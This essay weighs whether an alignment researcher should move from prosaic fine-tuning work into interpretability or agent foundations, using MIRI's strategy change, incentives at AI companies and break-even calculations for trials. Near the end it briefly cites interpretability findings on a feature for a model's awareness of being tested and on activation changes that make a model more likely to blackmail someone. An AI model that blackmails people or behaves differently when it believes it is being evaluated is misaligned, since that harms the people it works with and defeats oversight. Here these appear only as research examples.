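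In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". He couldn't tell whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. MIRI had received about $6.4 million in donations that year, so a lack of money didn't force it to change course. It even skipped its winter fundraiser, preferring to wait until it had firmer plans to put to donors. Some staff left because the change took MIRI away from work that particularly suited them, while others stayed to try to rescue the old ideas or explore new ones.

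In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. It wrote that if an old MIRI strategy turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch the failed belief/strategy and move on".

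One person at MIRI dissented in the same announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. The dissenter wanted more technical work that could support regulators, such as research on safety standards. MIRI's leaders could have agreed that MIRI was better at research than at policy and still switched to policy. If MIRI was ten times as good at research but its leaders thought research was a hundred times less likely to help in time, it should still have switched.

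Much of the burden of this change fell on the agent foundations researchers. MIRI announced that the researchers would be "parting ways" with the institute at the end of June 2024 and continuing independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had been out of a job for over a month and had no funding yet. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on looking for jobs and grants.

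A MIRI employee later described the team as a "slam dunk at the time" whose ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. That may well be true, but good past work doesn't show that MIRI should have kept paying for more of it. MIRI's reputation partly survived the change. In its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI aimed for $6 million and received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds. Some of those donors probably trusted MIRI because of its research, though they were now paying mainly for something else.

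DeepMind's interpretability researchers could begin their new work with the skills they already had. MIRI moved into work that its theorists had no special training for, so it kept its name and leaders but lost much of its research staff. If our researcher's employer wants to move its prosaic alignment team into agent foundations, it will face a problem closer to MIRI's.

### Why do people stay in the companies?

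In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes how safety arguments led alignment researchers to build more capable models. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued for scaling up language models partly because better safety research needed stronger models. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic, which Amodei went on to run, described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo thinks that by then it was hard to tell alignment research from work on making AI more capable.

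Ngo thinks many people wanted to influence something that felt important, and opportunities to do so tend to come with money, prestige and closeness to power. Prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He once downvoted a post by Adam Shimi about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, and now thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. People who doubt the field's current approach may also keep quiet to stay in the networks that give them money and a sense of security.

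None of these is a sunk cost, because next year's salary and friendships are real benefits of staying. But they mostly benefit our researcher herself, and they may bias her estimate of the value ratio.

Pay and prestige evidently weren't enough to keep some researchers at OpenAI. Fortune (2024) named eight, including the co-founder John Schulman, who left after the heads of the company's superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike had complained publicly that safety was taking a backseat to products. But he then joined Anthropic, and researchers who move between AI companies don't have to give up company work or the pay and standing that come with it.

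A researcher from the ACS research group replied to Ngo that people get almost no credit for what they choose not to do. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how much better language models might perform with space to write out intermediate reasoning. It published nothing about this because it didn't want to speed up AI, and it later had trouble keeping staff and finding funding. The researcher also pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, became well known by joining OpenAI and then leaving, and that few people would have noticed if he had refused to join.

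Another commenter wrote that he could probably earn ten times as much working on AI capabilities, but would much rather not die. The ACS researcher doubted that most people could keep refusing such offers. He thought they seldom knowingly choose to do harm for money, because their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and clever people find cleverer justifications. He would rather change the incentives than rely on self-sacrifice.

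Ngo interprets other people's motives as a participant, and he has already withdrawn a claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper. His theory would also make it too easy to dismiss anyone who stays at a company. He is more convincing about his own motives, since he gains little by admitting that he wanted prestige and avoided criticising his employer.

### Telling an asset from an excuse

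A team with a real asset should be able to name a task where the asset beats a low-effort alternative, and that task should be outside the method that produced the asset. DeepMind's researchers can name one for their skill with model internals, but for a long time they couldn't for their autoencoder scores, which improved without anyone knowing what the improvement was good for. If the only people who want an evaluation suite are the people who built it, it probably has little value for future work.

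It also helps to know what would make the team stop. Ngo suggests that people publicly state the beliefs their decisions depend on and admit when one turns out to be false. For example, he thinks if Amodei had said publicly that he didn't intend Anthropic to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, its employees would have found it easier to respond when it began to do so. Publishing disappointing results, as DeepMind's team did, is another good sign, because people who are protecting an investment have an incentive to keep such results to themselves.

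A worse sign is a conclusion that stays the same when the reasons for it change. According to Ngo, some alignment researchers used to defend faster AI progress by arguing that it would use up spare computing hardware early and so prevent a sudden jump later. Many people in the field now think better software alone might cause such a jump. If they are right, the earlier work brought the danger closer. If someone drops the hardware argument but still defends the same work for a new reason, that reason may be good, but other people should check it carefully.

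Our researcher could ask her manager who outside the team uses its tools, what the company would pay for them today and what result would persuade the company to change direction. Good answers may justify the company staying in prosaic alignment without justifying her staying. Whoever replaced her would have the same tools, machines and training records, so these are a reason for her to stay only if she would do more with them than that person would.

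## How can a researcher calculate whether to stay, switch or run a trial?

Our researcher can estimate how many years of useful work she has left, how long retraining would take and how productive she would be afterwards. From these she can work out how valuable studying AI cognition would have to be, compared with prosaic alignment, to justify a switch. The values in this section are illustrative, and she should replace them with her own.

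Let one unit be the good she does in a year of her present work. If she has *T* years left, staying yields *T* units. If she switches, she spends *r* years retraining, when we assume she produces nothing, and then works for *T* − *r* years. Her transfer fraction, *f*, is her yearly output after the switch divided by her yearly output before it. Multiplying by the value ratio, *v*, converts her new output into prosaic units, so switching yields

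*v* × *f* × (*T* − *r*),

and it is exactly as good as staying when

*v* = *T* ÷ (*f* × (*T* − *r*)).

She should switch if she thinks the true value ratio is higher than this break-even figure. Her six years of past work enter the formula only through her skills. General skill shortens *r*, while skill that is useful only for fine-tuning lowers *f* because it raises the output she would be giving up.

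The table gives the break-even value ratio for a transfer fraction of 0.6. A 40 percent pivot penalty would imply that fraction if it applied to everything she produced, but Hill and colleagues measured the impact of papers, so 0.6 is only a starting guess.

| Time spent retraining | 2 years left | 5 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
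| 2 years | Never worthwhile | 2.8 | 2.1 |

Retraining matters most when she has little time left. If she has two years, a year of retraining uses half of them, and the new work has to be worth more than three times as much as the old to justify switching. With more time this threshold falls, but never below about 1.7 (1 divided by 0.6), because she would still be less productive in each year of the new work than in the old. Ana's threshold of 2.5 came from the same calculation, with a transfer fraction of 0.4 and no retraining.

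A constant transfer fraction may be too pessimistic, since people keep learning. Suppose she has five years left, retrains for one, works at 0.6 of her old output for two, and matches her old output for the last two. Her break-even ratio is then 1.6 instead of 2.1.

She may find *T* hard to estimate, because her useful work could end when she retires, when AI can do it better or when AGI arrives. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to produce benefits within about ten years, and particularly values work that would do so within two to five. If she thinks she is equally likely to have two years or ten, she can put the average, six, into the formula, which gives a break-even ratio of 2.0 with a year of retraining. Using the average works as long as the shortest period is longer than the retraining.

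She can also use the formula to see which estimate to improve. Suppose her break-even ratio is 2.1. If she can't decide whether the true ratio is 3 or 5, she doesn't need to, because she should switch either way. If she can't decide between 1.5 and 3, refining her other estimates will hardly help. Raising the transfer fraction from 0.6 to 0.7, for example, only lowers the break-even ratio to 1.8, which is still between 1.5 and 3, so she would have to narrow down the true ratio itself.

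### Trying the work first

A researcher can't be sure of her transfer fraction until she has done some of the new work. Suppose she has five years left, needs one year of retraining and puts the value ratio at 2. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that interpretability would suit her, in which case her transfer fraction would be 0.9. Otherwise, it would be 0.3.

If the work suits her, switching yields 2 × 0.9 × 4, or 7.2 units. If it doesn't, switching yields 2 × 0.3 × 4, or 2.4. The probability-weighted average is 3.84, so she shouldn't switch without finding out more.

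Suppose she can spend three months on a trial that reveals whether the work suits her and also counts towards her year of retraining. If it suits her, she carries on and has lost no time. If not, she goes back to fine-tuning with 4.75 years left. On average, the trial is worth 0.3 × 7.2 + 0.7 × 4.75, or about 5.49 years of her present work, which is about six months more than staying.

| Plan | If the work suits her (30%) | If it doesn't (70%) | Average |
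|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Switch without a trial | 7.2 | 2.4 | 3.84 |
| Three-month trial that is always right | 7.2 | 4.75 | 5.49 |
| Three-month trial that is wrong one time in five | 6.71 | 4.28 | 5.01 |

The last row shows that if the trial is wrong one time in five, both when the work suits her and when it doesn't, nearly all the gain disappears. She would sometimes abandon work that suited her or commit to work that didn't. A trial is worth running only if it is reasonably accurate, so she should think about how to judge it before she starts.

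With these numbers, even a perfect trial is worth three months only if the chance that the work suits the researcher is above about 10 percent. She could check this first with a weekend project. Neel Nanda, who wrote *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, told a newcomer in a comment on the guide that a small weekend project teaches people more about whether they want to do interpretability than a lot of reading and thinking does. If she hates the project, she can probably skip the three-month trial.

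Nanda added that trying the work is less helpful to someone who wants to think deeply about how research would make AI safer. A trial can therefore improve a researcher's estimate of *f* but may not improve her estimate of *v* much. She might discover she is excellent at interpretability and still not know whether it matters more than fine-tuning.

Nanda's guide recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then doing projects of a few days each, then sprints of one or two weeks. Our researcher could adapt this by spending a month on the basics and two months on four two-week projects. Suppose someone suited to the work gets a useful result from half of these projects, and someone unsuited to it from one in ten. If she switches after a single useful result, her average is 4.87, which is worse than not running the trial, because an unsuited person has a 34 percent chance of getting at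 least one useful result by luck. If she requires two useful results out of four, the average is 5.17. She should write the rule down beforehand, because she will be tempted to relax it after one exciting result.

### Two weeks or four years?

Google DeepMind's team has a stricter rule for individual projects, its two-week limit (or "time box") on exploration. The team recommends setting the limit in advance and reviewing the work at the end, ideally with someone outside the project. A researcher who wants to continue but hasn't found a task to test her idea should extend only once, and should set a limit on the extension too.

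This rule is for choosing research directions, not careers. A project can fail because the idea was wrong, even if the researcher is well suited to the field. The team is happy for people to spend the next two weeks on another approach to the same problem. One failed time box isn't enough reason for our researcher to give up interpretability, because in the example above, someone suited to the work fails half the time.

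The team concedes that short time boxes may prevent breakthroughs and that some work, such as developing new model architectures, needs longer. Its members also disagree about how much undirected research the field needs. But the team thinks many researchers persist too long with unproductive ideas and few give up too soon.

It describes a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that might have failed the two-week test. The researchers began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chat model plays. They spent a month or two exploring without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. This gave them their first testable questions, such as whether holding the model to that direction made it harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team thinks the project might have made no progress if the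 researchers had needed something to test from the start. But Lindsey's team has unusually good research taste and is among the first to study new models, so it is more likely than most to come across something interesting. Our researcher could also study new models early if she moved to an interpretability team at a company that trains them.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent about a decade on the hard problems of alignment, partly at MIRI, thinks they need much longer. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), published under the name tsvibt, he argues that the most important problems, such as what values are and what a concept is, tend to be "illegible". Other people find it hard to see what the researcher is doing or why it matters, so she is less likely to get funding, a job, a mentor or collaborators. She also has to doubt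 assumptions she didn't know she had, and may have to return to the same question for years. After two weeks she would have nothing to test, so under DeepMind's rule she would drop the work whether or not it was any good.

In the comments, Benson-Tilsen says the obvious way to test whether newcomers can contribute is to pay them to investigate the problem afresh for one to four years. He admits this is expensive for everyone involved. He thinks most people who try realise fairly quickly that they are getting nowhere, which would make a long trial cheaper than it sounds, but he suspects success often takes perseverance too. He gives no evidence for this advice and says he doesn't know whether his attempts to mentor people succeeded.

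His views don't clearly favour any existing branch of research on AI cognition. He compares alignment researchers to ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon. He says most current research is like drawing better sketches of the moon, while some interpretability is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations is like mathematicians playing around, which would lead to calculus, but only after a very long time. If he is right and our researcher has five years left, neither interpretability nor agent foundations would be useful in time unless other people continued the work.

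### Which branches can a short trial test?

For mechanistic interpretability, DeepMind's view seems more plausible. Experiments on an existing model usually take hours or days, and our researcher would know within three months whether she could form a hypothesis about a model's internals and test it. More ambitious interpretability work doesn't necessarily need a longer trial. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that even trying to understand networks fully gives researchers good feedback. For example, they can write an explanation of when a feature becomes active, replace the real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. A newcomer could try this on one feature in a small model within a few weeks, even if the whole programme takes ten years.

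Learning theory is probably in between. Our researcher could soon find out whether she was good at measuring a model's geometry during training, but not whether she could extend the theory behind the measurements.

Short trials are least reliable in agent foundations. Dovetail, a small research group in the field, ran a three-month fellowship for four people from late 2024. The fellows spent most of it getting up to speed, and wrote four explanations of other people's work and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Dovetail's leader contrasts this with projects where people can train a small model, run an experiment and write a paper within three months. He extended the fellowship by four months because it had gone well, so he was evidently judging the fellows by something other than finished results.

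He is equally unsure about himself. After three years of research he had not produced a result, but he had received funding and conference invitations, and mathematical research felt entirely natural to him. If a full-time researcher couldn't judge his own ability after three years, our researcher shouldn't expect a clear answer after three months.

Dovetail (2025) describes its next fellowship as an extended work trial. It lasts ten weeks, and some fellows can stay for a year. Dovetail expects fellows to need about six weeks to learn enough to see how the ideas relate to the research problems, which leaves about four weeks to use what they have learned. It asks for a written report at the end but doesn't expect results by then. The group can still find out whether it enjoys working with a fellow and whether she follows the mathematics. She would therefore learn much more from a bad ten weeks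 than from a good ten weeks, which would be only weak evidence that she could eventually prove something important.

Benson-Tilsen recommends an exercise that could make a short trial more informative. A newcomer proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AGI, looks for the fundamental reason it can't work, and repeats this perhaps five times before moving on. He prefers complete designs because someone working on one component can easily leave the hard part to another. An experienced theorist could check within weeks whether our researcher had found the real flaws. Finding them wouldn't show that she could solve the problem, but it would be useful to learn that she kept missing flaws others saw at once.

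Suppose a reliable trial of agent foundations takes a year, retraining takes two, and she has five years left, with the same chances of a good or poor fit as before. If the work doesn't suit her, she goes back with four years left. On these assumptions, the trial is worth running only if the value ratio is above 2.7. With a three-month trial that nobody could pass, she would lose three months and learn nothing. A four-year trial would use up most of her remaining time, so it would amount to a decision to switch.

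### Keeping a way back

Benson-Tilsen accepts that working on the hard problems will probably require sacrifices, but he advises people to keep "lines of retreat" wherever they can. The interpretability example supports this advice, since the trial beats a blind switch only because the researcher can return if the work doesn't suit her. If she had to spend six more months finding a job like her old one, the average would fall from 5.49 to 5.14, and if she could never return, it would be 3.84. So she should ask her employer for three months' leave, or for a temporary place on its interpretability team, before she considers resigning.

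She may also decide that she isn't willing to make the sacrifice. Benson-Tilsen would rather people admit this ("I don't want to pay that really high price") than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that it addresses the hard problems. He thinks such self-deception is unhealthy and misleads others about what the field is working on. If the researcher believes that agent foundations is more valuable but doesn't want to risk two years without results, she can stay in prosaic alignment and say why. She doesn't have to lower her estimate of the value ratio to make staying look better for the world.

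### Moving part of the way

Our researcher could join a team that studies AI cognition and keep doing mostly engineering. Anthropic's 2026 advertisement for an interpretability research engineer requires no research experience, although Anthropic asked for some experience of empirical AI research in an earlier version. The engineers train autoencoders and build systems that let researchers edit a model's activations while it runs. Anthropic says engineering is a bottleneck in its interpretability research, which it now uses in safety audits with deadlines. It also advertises a job called *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, in which the engineer works closely with researchers and learns about the research along the way.

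Suppose this move had a transfer fraction of 0.9 and took three months of retraining. With five years left, her break-even ratio would be only 1.2. But she should use the value of an engineer's work on such a team, not that of its best discoveries. Companies have a reason to make their vacancies sound important, and AI agents may soon remove an engineering bottleneck.

Similar jobs exist in more theoretical research. In April 2026, Timaeus, a group of about 20 people who apply singular learning theory to alignment, advertised for a research engineer and several researchers, none of whom needed to know the theory in depth. One of the research jobs was for an experimentalist who knew enough theory to follow the project but would mainly run experiments quickly. Experience with evaluations was an advantage, so this job seems to suit our researcher better than the engineering one. Timaeus also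 wrote that its main bottleneck had shifted from doing the work to checking and supervising what AI had done, and her experience would help with that.

A partial move is a good way for a researcher to learn a team's methods and meet potential supervisors. It is less useful for testing whether she can choose research questions, because she could spend two years building tools for other people's questions. She could agree with her manager beforehand to spend part of her time on her own question.

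Benson-Tilsen has suggested a smaller step to around ten people, that they could keep their jobs, spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, and do more if it goes well. Matching the hours in three months of full-time work would take nearly two years. In the interpretability example, if the researcher used her spare time and learned as much per hour as in the full-time trial, her average would be about 5.3. A perfect full-time trial gives slightly more, 5.49, but this way she would never have to leave her job. If the five hours came out of her working week, her average would be about 5.1.

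He isn't sure that this has worked for anyone. It may have worked for him and another researcher who later joined MIRI, but at least some of those jobs had nothing to do with AI safety. He guesses that people with jobs close to alignment tend to adopt their employer's opinions and lose the energy or independence to think seriously for themselves. Our researcher has that kind of job. Five hours a week might be enough for small interpretability experiments, particularly if AI agents run them while she is at work, but it seems much too little for questions that need months of continuous thought.

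### Common errors

Someone who is keen to switch may overestimate the gain by assuming that all her skill will transfer and that she won't need retraining. If the value ratio is 1.5 and she has five years left, she might compare 7.5 units from switching with 5 from staying. With a transfer fraction (*f*) of 0.6 and a year of retraining (*r*), switching yields only 3.6. She should estimate *f* and *r* for the particular job she would do, since figures that are reasonable for an engineer on an interpretability team would be badly wrong for someone proving theorems.

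A researcher who is reluctant to switch may count her past effort twice. Suppose the value ratio is 2.5, so switching yields 6 units and staying yields 5. The transfer fraction of 0.6 already accounts for the skill she would no longer use. If she subtracts another 2 units because that skill would be "wasted", switching falls to 4 and she stays by mistake. The fresh-start test can catch this error, because a newcomer with the same skills would have no reason to subtract anything for waste.

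A researcher can also easily judge both options by the standards of the agenda they already know. If our researcher asks how much each project raises a safety score, fine-tuning will nearly always win, because it is designed to raise scores. An interpretability researcher who asks how much each project explains will reach the opposite conclusion. DeepMind's team, which once relied on reconstruction scores for its autoencoders, now warns against testing an insight only by interpretability's own standards. In the team's view, evidence that a feature seems to represent awareness of being tested is weaker than evidence that changing the model's activations makes the model more likely to blackmail someone.

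Our researcher could ask a colleague from each side to agree on a test before her trial begins. They might choose a model that neither has studied and see who better predicts its behavior in an untested situation. If the colleagues can't agree on any result that would count as success for both kinds of work, they probably disagree about the value ratio, and she should find out why before she spends three months measuring her transfer fraction.
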